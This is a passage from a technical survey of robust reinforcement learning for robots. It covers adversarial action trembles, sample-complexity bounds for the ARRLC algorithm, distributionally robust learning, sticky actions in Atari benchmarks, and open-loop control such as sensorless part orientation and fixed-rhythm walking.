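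Ayabe and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of situations in the training data. Expert recordings contain few stumbles or recoveries. When they used recordings of less skilled policies, the worst-fault average rose from 595 to 3,281 on HalfCheetah and from −1,280 to 1,711 on Ant, but the HalfCheetah score without a fault fell by about half.

They also tried adding faults to the expert data, which mostly failed. With adversarial faults in the recordings, the average score when Hopper was tested without faults fell from 2,533 to 454. But they changed only the recorded actions, not the recorded rewards or next states. If an expert commanded a torque of 0.5 and the fault factor was 0.7, the altered record pairs the expert's good result with a torque of 0.35. An algorithm that stays close to the data will then command 0.35 on a healthy robot, which reproduces the fault.

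The scores on two robots fit this explanation. The policies trained on altered data scored 454 on a healthy Hopper and 857 on a healthy HalfCheetah, not far from the 376 and 595 that expert-trained policies scored with the worst fault. Ant's scores fit less well. The result is therefore a warning about mislabelled data, and recordings from robots with real faults might still help.

### Changes in mass, friction and load

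Tessler and colleagues' mass test suggested that training against bad actions might also prepare a robot for a changed body. Zubia, Simão and Jansen tested this in *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances*, using a small simulated robot that drives among hazards and is penalised for unsafe behaviour. They trained it with random action noise or with an adversary's actions blended into its own, then tested it on 64 combinations of mass and friction, with both values between 0.5 and 1.5 times those used in training.

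In the simplest of three environments, the worst cost was 805 for a robot trained without noise. Training with random noise at a weight of 0.23 cut it to 2.3, but a weight of 0.17 left it at 781. Blending in the adversary's actions gave equally erratic results, with worst costs of 791, 38.5 and 743 at weights of 0.23, 0.29 and 0.35. Zubia and colleagues trained one batch of agents per setting and warn against drawing conclusions about the best weight. Some agents clearly became robust to changed physics, but the weight did not predict which ones.

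They also prove that a policy stays safe in the new environment if it is safe under every model within a certain distance of the training model. The theorem does not show that action noise produces such a policy, and the uneven costs suggest that it often doesn't.

Another approach puts the uncertainty directly into the dynamics. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, let the next-state distribution p differ from the training distribution p̂ as long as their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, stays below a budget k. The worst average value under that limit is

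max_β [ −(1/β) log Σ_s' p̂(s') e^(−βV(s')) − k/β ]

A larger β puts more weight on bad next states. The formula replaces a search over all allowed distributions with a search for one number, which a small network learns to predict.

Suppose a step leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. A divergence budget of 0.05 lets the adversary raise the chance of the bad state to about 0.21, which lowers the average value from 0.9 to 0.79. But if the training model gives the bad state zero probability, no finite budget lets the adversary make it possible, because the divergence would be infinite. A divergence budget around a deterministic simulator therefore allows no uncertainty. Trembles, by contrast, can send the robot to a state that its command would never reach, provided that some other action leads there. So neither uncertainty set contains the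 other.

Kim and Sreenath avoid this by training on simulators with different physical parameters and giving more weight to those in which the current policy does badly. In tests on Walker2d, they varied mass, inertia, friction and torque separately from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values. Their method performed similarly to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, within the training range of 0.8 to 1.2, and its performance declined much less than PPO's outside that range.

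In a harder task, a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, had to move a load on a cable along a set path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The test used a 0.5 kg load and a 1 m cable, with random forces over twice the training range.

| Method | Error in training conditions (cm) | Error in test conditions (cm) | Crashes in test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
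| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| PPO with randomised physics | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| RARL (trained against an adversary's forces) | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| Kim and Sreenath | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

The tracking errors cover only flights that did not crash, which makes the methods that crashed often look better than they were. The crash rates come from 20 episodes, and a method with no crashes in 20 could still have a true crash rate of up to about 14 per cent. The test therefore doesn't establish that the new method crashes less often than PPO with randomised physics, though the new method's tracking error was about a third lower.

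## Learning a worst-case policy from limited experience

The methods in the last section improve with experience, but none has a bound on how much experience it needs. In *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, Guanlin Liu and colleagues prove such a bound for problems small enough to fit in a table. Their algorithm, Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates (ARRLC), is given the tremble rate but not the transition probabilities or rewards, so it must learn both which actions are good and which ones an adversary would use.

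### Regret, sample complexity and certificates

The learner practises in episodes of H steps, all starting from the same state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no episode can earn more than H. Write V* for the best worst-case value that any policy achieves from the start, and V(π_k) for the worst-case value of the policy the learner has chosen for episode k. Its regret after K episodes is

Regret(K) = Σ_k [ V* − V(π_k) ]

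This total measures the quality of the chosen policies, not the reward collected in practice. The average gap between the chosen policies and the best one shrinks toward zero if the total grows more slowly than K, but persists if the total grows in proportion to K.

A low total can still include some very bad episodes. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) gives clinical trials and self-driving cars as cases where good average performance is not enough. The alternative is to bound the sample complexity, which is the number of episodes the learner needs to identify a policy within τ of the best with probability at least 1 − δ.

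Both bounds are fixed in advance and cover the hardest problem of a given size, whereas a certificate is computed from the learner's own data. It is an interval that, with high probability, contains both V* and V(π_k), so its width bounds the gap between the current policy's value and the optimal value. *Policy Certificates* (2018) introduced the idea with ORLC, an algorithm for ordinary MDPs that ARRLC extends. Steier recommends deploying a policy only once its certificate is narrow enough for the task.

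### One episode of ARRLC

For every state s, action b and step h, ARRLC keeps an upper estimate U_h(s, b) and a lower estimate L_h(s, b) of the value of executing b, allowing for later trembles. The upper estimate starts at H − h + 1, the maximum total reward from the remaining steps, and the lower estimate starts at 0.

At each step, the agent picks the action with the highest upper estimate, so it tries actions that might be good. The adversary picks the action with the lowest lower estimate, so ARRLC also tries actions that might be disastrous. ARRLC executes the agent's action with probability 1 − ε and the adversary's with probability ε. The training environment executes every action exactly as given, and ARRLC produces the trembles.

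ARRLC then adds one to N, the number of times it has executed that action in that state at that step. It also updates the average reward r̂ and the observed frequencies P̂ of the next states. After the episode, it works backward from the last step and recomputes the estimates for every action it has tried:

U_h(s, b) = min{ H − h + 1, r̂ + Σ_s' P̂(s') U_{h+1}(s') + θ }

L_h(s, b) = max{ 0, r̂ + Σ_s' P̂(s') L_{h+1}(s') − θ }

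The margin θ allows for errors in r̂ and P̂:

θ = √(2vι/N) + √(2r̂ι/N) + w/H + (24H² + 7H + 7)ι/(3N)

Here v is the variance of the next state's value, computed using the midpoint of its two estimates, and w is the average gap between those estimates. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and ι = log(2SAHK/δ). The margin shrinks as N grows and as the next states' values become better known.

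The estimates for a state combine those for the two chosen actions with weights 1 − ε and ε, as in the worst-case Bellman equation. Suppose ε = 0.2 and the starting state has these estimates:

| Action | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 5 | 8 |
| Wait | 6 | 7 |
| Right | 1 | 6 |

The agent picks "forward" and the adversary picks "right". The upper value is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6, and the lower value is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. If the estimates are valid, no policy can guarantee more than 7.6, because no action is worth more than 8 and the adversary can always choose one worth at most 6. The current policy guarantees at least 4.2, because "forward" is worth at least 5 and no action is worth less than 1. The certificate therefore runs from 4.2 to 7.6, and the policy's guarantee is at most 3.4 below the best possible. These bounds hold even if "right" is not the most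 harmful action.

When training ends, ARRLC returns the policy with the narrowest certificate.

### How many episodes are enough

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret(K) ≤ c [ √(SAH³K) ι + S²AH³ι² ]

and that the returned policy is within τ of the best once

K ≥ c [ SAH³ι²/τ² + S²AH³ι²/τ ]

where c stands for a constant that does not depend on the problem. The second result follows from the proof of the first, which bounds the sum of all K certificate widths. The narrowest certificate is no wider than the average, so dividing the bound by K limits its width.

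The tremble rate appears in neither formula. According to the abstract of the 2024 journal version, robustness to trembles comes "without additional complexity costs". General algorithms for two-player games could also learn this policy, but their bounds are larger by a factor of A or H². ARRLC needs less experience because only one of the two chosen actions runs at each step, so it can learn about single actions instead of pairs. Robust games in general don't allow this reduction. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) shows that, for long enough games, even the lower bound depends on the number of joint actions.

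Liu and colleagues call ARRLC minimax optimal, meaning that no algorithm can have a substantially better guarantee for the hardest problem of a given size. Every algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/τ² episodes on some ordinary MDP. An ordinary MDP is the case ε = 0, so this lower bound also applies to any algorithm that must handle all tremble rates. ARRLC's leading term matches the bound apart from the logarithmic factor ι². But this does not show that learning is as hard at ε = 0.2 as at ε = 0. At ε = 1, for example, commands have no effect, so every policy is equally good and no learning is needed.

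The formulas give very large numbers of episodes even for a small problem. Suppose the problem is a grid with 20 cells, four actions and 10 steps per episode, and the goal is a policy within 0.5 of the best with 95 per cent confidence. Without logarithms, the leading term is 320,000 episodes and the other term is 3.2 million. The leading term is the larger one only when τ is below 1/S, which is 0.05 here. Including ι², which is about 1,050, and setting c to 1 gives 3.7 billion episodes, which would take more than a thousand years at one step per second.

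The certificates are equally slow to become useful. The last term of θ is about 26,700/N, so an action's upper estimate at the first step can't fall below its initial value of 10 until ARRLC has tried that action about 2,700 times. The formulas are more useful for showing that doubling the length of an episode multiplies the required number of tries by about eight.

Liu and colleagues also analyse AR-UCBH, a variant that does not estimate transition probabilities and updates only the state and action it has just visited. Its bound is about SAH⁵ι/τ², which has H⁵ where ARRLC's bound has H³, but only one factor of ι. For the 20-cell grid, this gives about 1 billion episodes, fewer than ARRLC's bound. ARRLC's bound is smaller only at higher accuracy.

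### Tests on a cliff and a pendulum

The experiments used CliffWalking and InvertedPendulum, with 100 steps per episode. ARRLC trained with ε = 0.2. In the tests, a perturbation replaced the chosen action with a probability that varied between tests. The replacement was either a random action or a fixed one, which was a step down towards the cliff in CliffWalking and a force of 0.5 newtons to the left on the cart in InvertedPendulum. Liu and colleagues averaged the rewards over 100 runs.

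They report that ARRLC earned much more total reward than ORLC, which does not plan for trembles. It also converged faster than robust temporal-difference learning, a 2019 method by Klima and colleagues that has no bound on its sample complexity. Training took about 5 seconds per 100 episodes on the cliff and 22 on the pendulum, on one processor core.

The step down is close to the worst tremble for a robot walking beside the cliff. The push to the left is a weaker test, because it helps whenever the pole leans left and the cart has to move under it. The pendulum's position and speed also vary continuously, so the theorem covers at most a version that divides them into a finite number of bins.

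### When the worst case leads somewhere new

ARRLC can train on every possible tremble because each one is an action the robot can take itself. In a general robust MDP, the worst case may include states that the robot never reaches in training.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can make learning impossible. Its example has a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, which gives none. In training, the robot starts in the good state and stays there whatever it does. One action in the bad state is more likely than the others to return the robot to the good state, but the robot can't learn which one because it never visits the bad state in training.

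Suppose those chances are 0.9 and 0.1, an episode has three steps, and the adversary can shift 0.1 of the probability at each step. In the worst case, the robot enters the bad state after the first step with probability 0.1. Choosing the wrong action there loses 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 per episode. Since training reveals nothing about which action is right, any learner loses at least 0.04 per episode on average in one of the two possible versions of the problem. Its regret after a million episodes is at least 40,000.

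A small chance of reaching the bad state in training doesn't help much. If that chance is 2^(−H) for an episode of H steps, a robot with 25-step episodes would reach the bad state about once in 34 million episodes. A simulator that can start from any state does help, because the learner can practise in the bad state directly.

ARRLC avoids this difficulty because it guards only against trembles. In the example, neither action leads from the good state to the bad one, so no tremble does either. Trembles at rate ε change the next-state distribution by at most ε in total variation distance, so a robust MDP that allows every change of that size covers all the trembles. It also covers jumps to states that no action could reach. An engineer worried about the oil patch from the last section needs to guard against this larger set of changes, and may not be able to learn how from practice alone.

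Lu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the worst state has value zero whatever the robot does there, so their algorithm has nothing to learn about it. This assumption fits a fall that wrecks the robot, but not one after which someone puts it back on the ledge. Under the assumption, the algorithm needs about min(H, 1/ρ) H²SA/τ² episodes, where ρ is the largest change in total variation distance that the adversary can make. This is the rate for ordinary MDPs when ρ = 0, and it is lower when ρ exceeds 1/H.

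### Measuring the gap between practice and the worst case

*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces that assumption with a number, C, called the "supremal visitation ratio". C is the largest ratio, over all policies, steps and states, between the probability of being in a state in the worst case and the same probability in training. The paper's algorithm, ORBIT, has regret proportional to √(CK) for large K, where K is the number of episodes, and the paper proves that no algorithm can improve on this dependence. The number of episodes needed therefore grows in proportion to C. In the paper's hard examples, C is 2^(2A), where A is the number of actions, so it exceeds a million with ten actions.

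In a small test problem, a robot reaches an important state with probability β in training and β + 1/3 in the worst case, and C is 3 + 1/β. At β = 0.01, C is 103, and 1,000 training episodes would include about ten visits to the state, or about one for each of the ten actions available there. He et al. found that the learned policy got worse as they reduced β.

If the robot practised only its own commands beside a ledge, it would never fall in training, so this ratio would be infinite. With ARRLC, the robot also executes the adversary's choices, so it practises under the same kind of trembles it must withstand later.

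Papers differ on which uncertainty sets cause the difficulty. *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) associates it with total variation sets. For sets of size σ based on the χ² divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, the paper gives a sample complexity of H⁵(1 + σ)SA/τ² and assumes nothing about visits. But the hard examples of He and colleagues include χ² sets, and a simple chain supports them.

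Suppose a robot faces 60 gates in a row. In training, each gate lets it through with probability 1/2 and otherwise diverts it to a safe state worth more than 10. After the last gate, one of two actions earns 10 and the other earns nothing. In training, the robot reaches this choice about once in 10¹⁸ episodes. With σ = 1, the adversary can open every gate, so in the worst case the robot always reaches it. For τ = 1, the formula gives fewer than 10¹² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the formula cannot hold for every problem.

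### FrozenLake with reversed moves

He and colleagues also tested ORBIT on FrozenLake. During training, the ice was much less slippery than the default. The intended move happened with probability 0.9 and each perpendicular move with probability 0.05. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of 25 steps, and the agent earned a reward of 1 only if it ended the episode at the goal. In the tests, the environment reversed the chosen action with a probability between 0 and 0.3. This disturbance is a tremble, although ORBIT plans for general changes in the transitions. The robust versions beat the non-robust one "in most cases".

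The total variation version allowed changes of up to 0.15. On open ice, this covers reversal rates up to about 0.17, so the harsher tests exceeded what the policy was designed to handle.

The program also left out most of the exploration bonus, the amount that the theory adds to the value of rarely tried actions. For 95 per cent confidence on a 16-cell lake, the theoretical bonus would keep every upper estimate at its maximum until the agent had tried an action in a cell about 60,000 times, but the whole training run had only 25,000 steps. He and colleagues used a tuned constant instead, about 0.00003 for the total variation version. The test therefore supports planning against the worst case, but gives little evidence about the exploration theorem.

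### What fails without each assumption

ARRLC's theorem applies only to finite numbers of states and actions because the algorithm counts visits to each state-action pair. Four sensor readings with 20 bins each give 160,000 states, and one term of the bound grows with the square of the number of states. Steier describes bounds for ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards and transitions that are linear in d known features. These bounds grow as d³H⁴/τ² and depend on the number of features instead of the number of states. Extending them to adversarial trembles would need a separate proof.

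The engineer must also know the tremble rate, but an overestimate is safe because the worst-case guarantee covers every lower rate. An underestimate weakens the guarantee. If the engineer assumes a rate of 0.01 and the true rate is 0.02, the coupling argument from the slippery grid shows that a 10-step policy can fall short of its guaranteed value by up to 0.54.

Finally, the learner must be able to experience the harmful actions and record which action actually ran. At ε = 0.2, about 89 per cent of 10-step practice episodes include at least one action chosen by the adversary, which is acceptable in a simulator but risks falls on a real ledge. If the engineer forbids a dangerous action during training but it could still occur as a tremble, the lower and upper estimates of its value stay at 0 and 10 at the first step. The certificate remains valid, but that action alone keeps it at least 0.2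 × 10 = 2 wide, however long the robot practises. If the engineer already knows that the action ends the run with no reward, entering its value as 0 by hand removes that part of the gap without the robot having to fall.

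## Control without sensors: memorised Atari play, part feeding and open-loop walking

Every policy so far has used closed-loop control, in which each command depends on sensor readings. In open-loop control, the designer fixes the whole list of commands in advance, and the robot runs it without using sensor readings.

Open-loop control can earn as much reward as a policy that observes the state if the designer knows the starting state, every command runs as given, and each action has a single fixed result. Any policy then produces one sequence of commands, and a robot that replays the sequence without sensing earns the same reward. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024) point out in *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* that the best sequence can also be easier to find than the best policy, because a sequence needs one action per time step and a policy needs one for every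 state.

After a tremble, however, the robot is no longer where it was planned to be, and it cannot detect this. Whether the error matters depends on what the remaining actions in the list do from the wrong position.

### Two corridors

A robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor and has to finish in cell 10. Each "right" command moves it one cell with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in place.

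In the first corridor, the floor continues past cell 10, so the robot must stop exactly there. If the list contains ten commands, all ten must work, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. An eleventh command raises the chance only to 38 per cent, because exactly one command must then fail. With twelve commands, the chance drops to 23 per cent because the robot usually overshoots.

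The second corridor has a wall just beyond cell 10, so extra commands do no harm. A list of fourteen commands succeeds if at most four fail, which happens about 99 per cent of the time. The same list works at least as well from any other cell, so the designer doesn't need to know where the robot starts.

A robot that can sense its position does not need the wall. It commands "right" until it reaches cell 10 and then commands "stay". Its chance of arriving within fourteen commands is the same 99 per cent, so the wall can replace the sensor in this task.

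The wall cannot compensate for every kind of tremble, though. If a failed command moves the robot one cell left instead of leaving it in place, the last command can move it away from the wall. The robot's chance of finishing in cell 10 then never exceeds about 89 per cent, however long the list is.

### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

Without sensing, robustness has to come from dynamics that absorb errors. To see how much this matters, suppose that a tremble moves the robot a distance D from its planned path, and that each later step multiplies the deviation by a factor λ. At tremble rate ε, the average deviation after T steps is then at most

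εD (1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(T−1))

With ε = 0.01, D = 1 metre and T = 100, this is 10 centimetres for λ = 0.9 and 1 metre for λ = 1. For λ = 1.1 it is more than a kilometre, so the list is useless long before the end.

Eberhard and colleagues make the same distinction. A fixed list of actions can work even over a long run if disturbances are small and the system is stable and not chaotic. Unless the actions vibrate the pivot, a fixed list cannot keep an inverted pendulum balanced, because the slightest lean grows. Swinging the pendulum up needs no feedback if nothing disturbs it.

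Their learning algorithm improves a list of commands by trial and error. It runs the list, then works backward through the run to find how the total reward would respond to a small change at each step. For a system with one state variable x, one command u and next state f(x, u), the recursion is

m_t = ∂r/∂x + (∂f/∂x) m_{t+1}

where m_t is the gain in future reward per unit of change in the state at step t. Changing the command at step t then alters the total reward at the rate ∂r/∂u + (∂f/∂u) m_{t+1}, and the algorithm moves every command a little in the direction that raises the total. The factor ∂f/∂x is the λ of the calculation above, since it measures how much of a deviation survives to the next step.

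The algorithm has to observe the state during training, but the finished list of actions runs without sensors. On simulated Ant and HalfCheetah robots, with episodes of 100 steps, the lists received about as much reward as soft actor-critic, although the starting position varied slightly between episodes and only soft actor-critic could respond to it. Eberhard and colleagues also recorded the actions of the trained soft actor-critic policies and replayed them in new episodes without observing the state, and these replays received less reward.

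### Memorised Atari play

The best-known success of memorised commands came in games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. Researchers test general learning methods on these games using the Arcade Learning Environment, a software package that lets programs play them. If a program starts a game the same way and sends the same commands, it gets the same result.

Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain why people never noticed that the games were deterministic. Many games used a random-number generator with a fixed starting value, but it advanced on every frame, including those of the title screen. The delay before a person began to play was enough to make each game different, but a program has no such delay.

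*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2018) describes a program called the Brute that exploits the determinism of the Atari emulator. It stores the histories it has tried in a tree, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. It treats every history as a separate situation, so it learns nothing general about the game. In an earlier evaluation, it still outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

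Machado and colleagues introduced "sticky actions" to discourage memorisation. On each frame, with probability 0.25, the environment ignores the agent's new action and repeats the last action it executed. The table shows average scores after 50 million frames of training, with and without sticky actions, for the Brute and for DQN, the original neural-network version of Q-learning.

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
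|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, DQN's scores changed by no more than 11 per cent. The Brute lost between 62 and 96 per cent of its score in every game except Freeway, where its score was already close to zero. It had trained with sticky actions before the test, so a change in conditions does not explain the drop. The Brute fails because it stores values for specific histories, and one late command starts a new history for which those values no longer help. If the command changes on each of 20 successive frames, the chance that all 20 commands run on time is only 0.3 per cent.

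Varying only the start of the game is a weaker remedy. Machado and colleagues point out that the rest of the game stays deterministic, so a program like the Brute still performs well. It can memorise one sequence of actions for each start.

Hausknecht and Stone compared several kinds of randomness on 61 games, using two sets of evolved agents. One set evolved without randomness and relied on memorised sequences, while the other evolved with a random action on 0.5 per cent of frames. Random actions at that rate were enough to ruin the memorised play. Repeating the last action ruined it just as thoroughly, but did very little harm to the agents that had evolved with randomness.

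### A tremble that depends on the last action

Sticky actions satisfy the keep condition with ε = 0.25, but they don't fit the execution channel defined at the start, because the replacement depends on history. If c is the action that ran on the previous frame and the agent commands a different action a, then

G(a | c, a) = 1 − ε and G(c | c, a) = ε

A command always runs if it matches the last executed action. Suppose the agent sees the same screen twice and commands "left" both times. The command fails a quarter of the time if the last executed action was "right", but never if it was "left". The screen and the command together therefore do not determine the probabilities of what comes next, so the game is no longer an MDP in its original states.

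Adding the last executed action to the state repairs this. The state becomes the pair (s, c), and the probability of moving to (s', b) is

P(s', b | s, c, a) = G(b | c, a) P(s' | s, b)

This depends only on the current pair and the command, so the enlarged problem is an MDP. It has more states than the original, up to 18 times as many for an Atari controller with 18 possible actions.

The Bellman equation for the enlarged problem is

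V(s, c) = (1 − ε) max_a q(s, a) + ε q(s, c)

q(s, b) = r(s, b) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, b) V(s', b)

As with uniform trembles on the grid, the command affects only the first term of V, so an agent can play optimally without storing its previous action if q is known.

The agent's caution comes from the final term, V(s', b), which includes the chance that b runs again on the next frame. This matters in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off. Machado and colleagues note that an agent can send "do nothing" while still in the air, so that the jump has probably stopped repeating by the time the agent lands near an edge. This doesn't protect the agent from uniformly random actions, which could produce a fatal jump on any frame it spends at the edge.

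A new action is delayed by k frames with probability ε^k(1 − ε), so the average delay at ε = 0.25 is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the documentation for the current software, 0.25 was the highest value at which human testers noticed no lag. Most agents choose a new action only every four frames, and at this value the chance that all four repeat the old action is 0.4 per cent.

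Sticky actions are now the default, but not in every version. The Farama Foundation lists a 25 per cent repeat probability for the v0 and v5 environments and zero for v4, so a high score on a v4 game could still come from memorisation.

### Orienting parts with walls and jaws

Factory robots often have to turn parts to a known orientation before assembly, and walls can help with this as they did in the corridor. *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation* (Erdmann and Mason, 1988) describes a robot arm that tilts a tray in a planned sequence after a flat object lands in it at a random angle. The object slides into walls and corners, and sometimes two different starting orientations end up the same. For some objects, a suitable sequence leaves only one possible orientation. Erdmann and Mason tested such sequences on a real arm and reported that "sometimes the programs work".

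Goldberg (1993), in *Orienting Polygonal Parts without Sensors*, replaced the tray with an ordinary gripper with two parallel jaws. When the jaws close on a flat part, the part turns until its width between them reaches a local minimum, which happens when an edge lies flat against a jaw. A range of starting angles leads to the same final angle, so each squeeze removes some uncertainty about the part's angle.

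Two squeezes are enough for a rectangle with sides in the ratio 3 to 2. If φ is the angle between the long side and the jaws, the width between the jaws is

3 sin φ + 2 cos φ

for φ between 0 and 90 degrees. The width is greatest at φ = 56.3 degrees. A rectangle at a smaller angle turns until its long sides lie against the jaws, and one at a larger angle turns until its short sides do.

After the first squeeze, the rectangle is in one of these two positions, but the robot does not know which. The gripper then opens, turns by 45 degrees and closes again. In both cases the long side is at 45 degrees to the jaws, which is less than 56.3, so the long sides end up against the jaws. The rectangle can rotate by up to 11.3 degrees in either direction between the squeezes without changing the result.

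This plan can tolerate some trembles as well. If the jaws fail to close on 10 per cent of commands, both squeezes work with probability 0.81. Repeating a squeeze at the same angle does no harm, so the robot can do each one three times, which raises the probability of at least one working squeeze at both angles to 0.998.

Goldberg proved that a sequence of squeezes can orient any flat polygonal part, apart from ambiguities due to symmetry. His algorithm builds the plan backward. It starts with the widest range of angles that one squeeze can reduce to a single angle. It then looks for a wider range that one squeeze can shrink enough to fit inside the first, and so on until it has covered every starting angle. The search cannot get stuck because a squeeze leaves the width of a range unchanged on average over all positions, so if it doesn't preserve the width everywhere, it must shrink the range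 somewhere.

The theorem assumes that there is no friction between the part and the jaws and that both jaws touch the part at the same moment. In reality one jaw always touches first, so Goldberg also analysed a version in which the gripper pushes the part with one jaw before closing. In the laboratory, using two different robots, this version worked as predicted "in almost all trials". Occasionally a part did not turn far enough during the push. He suggests that the push was too short or the estimate of the part's centre of mass was wrong. Neither error is a tremble, because the gripper carried out the planned actions.

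The commands do not need careful planning if the walls remove enough uncertainty. In *Sensorless Pose Determination Using Randomized Action Sequences*, Mannam, Volkov and colleagues (2019) simulated an L-shaped Allen key in a tray and ran 43 random sequences of 50 tilts, each from 10,000 random starts. In 29 of the sequences, the key finished in the same region of the tray and the same range of angles from every start. The fastest took eight tilts, compared with five for Erdmann and Mason's planned sequence. The regions were coarse (a quarter of the tray in each direction and 90 degrees of rotation), so this result does not guarantee enough precision for a gripper.

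Uneven friction on the tray floor makes the walls less effective, because it turns the key unpredictably as it slides. Mannam and colleagues tested their best sequence with 20 friction patterns. The sequence still brought the key to one region in 10 of the 13 patterns where friction varied little, but in none of the seven where it varied more. In 500 runs on a real arm, one sequence reduced the uncertainty, though less than in simulation.

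### Walking to a fixed rhythm

Legged robots seem an unlikely case for open-loop control, since a small loss of balance can grow into a fall. Yet Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, got simulated robots to walk, hop and swim with a fixed rhythm. Each joint i follows the target angle

target_i(t) = a_i sin(θ_i(t) + φ_i) + b_i

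The amplitude a_i, offset b_i and phase shift φ_i differ between joints. The phase θ_i advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, roughly matching when a leg swings forward and when it pushes against the ground. The whole gait has about a dozen adjustable numbers, and a search program tries many settings and keeps those with the highest total reward.

The table compares average scores after one million training steps.

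| Robot | Soft actor-critic | DDPG | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 265 | 1,235 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 11,267 | 2,400 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,240 | 1,241 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 25 | 356 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 563 | 1,508 |

The fixed rhythm outscored soft actor-critic only on Swimmer, a snake-like robot that cannot fall over. On HalfCheetah it scored less than a quarter as much as soft actor-critic. But on Walker2d, which has to stay upright, it scored more than twice as much as DDPG.

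Raffin and colleagues then corrupted one of the learned policies' sensor signals by adding random noise, setting it to zero, or fixing it at a large constant. Soft actor-critic's performance fell quickly, and the other learned policies also got worse. The open-loop scores did not change, because the rhythm does not use the signal. In another test, they applied a force of 5 newtons in a random direction on 5 per cent of steps, about 50 times per episode. These pushes did lower the open-loop scores, and Raffin and colleagues acknowledge that a blind gait cannot recover from a fall.

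The sensor tests are weaker evidence against closed-loop control than they appear. Soft actor-critic learned to ignore the affected signal when trained with noise on it, so the original policies depended on a signal that was evidently unnecessary for walking.

Nor is the open-loop robot entirely without sensors. A standard controller turns each target angle into a torque:

torque = k_p (target − actual angle) − k_d × joint speed

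The controller measures every joint at every step and pulls it back towards its target, so it can correct small errors. Raffin and colleagues count the controller as part of the environment, since most real robots come with one. A broken joint sensor would disrupt it, but the tests corrupted only the policies' inputs.

They also ran both kinds of controller on a real cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs in its joints. In simulation, soft actor-critic reached 0.81 metres per second and the fixed rhythm 0.55. On the real robot, soft actor-critic reached only 0.04 and the fixed rhythm 0.36. The learned policy sent rapid, jerky commands that the real motors could not follow well. It was trained without two standard precautions, random variation in the physics and a penalty for jerky movement, so the result does not show that a learned policy would fail with them.

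### How much a sensor can add

An engineer with a good open-loop plan may want to know whether a sensor is worth buying. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) derives an upper limit on the reward that any policy can achieve with a given sensor, however much computing power the robot has.

For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, the limit depends on two numbers. One is R₀, the highest average reward that a blind robot can earn. The other is I, the mutual information between the sensor reading and the true state, which measures how much the reading reduces uncertainty about the state. With

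kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

the best average reward with the sensor is at most the largest p for which kl(p, R₀) ≤ I.

For example, a part is equally likely to be in either of two bins, and the robot earns 1 for reaching into the correct one. A blind robot earns 0.5 on average. A camera that identifies the correct bin 80 per cent of the time provides 0.278 bits of information, and the formula gives a limit of exactly 0.8. The robot can reach this limit by always following the camera.

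In a harder task where a blind robot earns only 0.1, the same amount of information cannot raise the reward above 0.33. If the blind robot already earns 0.95, even a perfect sensor can add at most 0.05.

For longer tasks, Majumdar and colleagues apply the limit backward from the last step. The method allows random transitions, so it covers trembles, but it requires a finite number of actions.

One example is a row of five cells: cell 1, cell 2, the goal, cell 4 and a pool of lava. A robot is equally likely to start in any cell except the lava. Over five steps, it earns 1 for each step at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere. Once it reaches the goal or the lava, it stays there. A wall to the left of cell 1 makes a blind plan possible, because the commands "left, right, right" lead to the goal from every start.

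This plan earns 3.425 on average. If the sensor's readings are pure noise, the computed limit for any policy is 3.5, so none could improve on the plan by more than 0.075. A robot that always knew its cell could take the direct route and earn 4.1, so a perfect sensor would add at most 0.675 to the plan's average.

In this example, every move works. If each command instead had a 10 per cent chance of leaving the robot in place, the plan would become dangerous in cell 4, because if "left" fails there, the next command is likely to send the robot into the lava. Commanding "left" three times before switching to "right" would cut the chance that the robot is still in cell 4 to one in a thousand. This would delay robots that start in cells 1 and 2, so it makes sense only if they have more than five steps.

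### A planned path with small corrections

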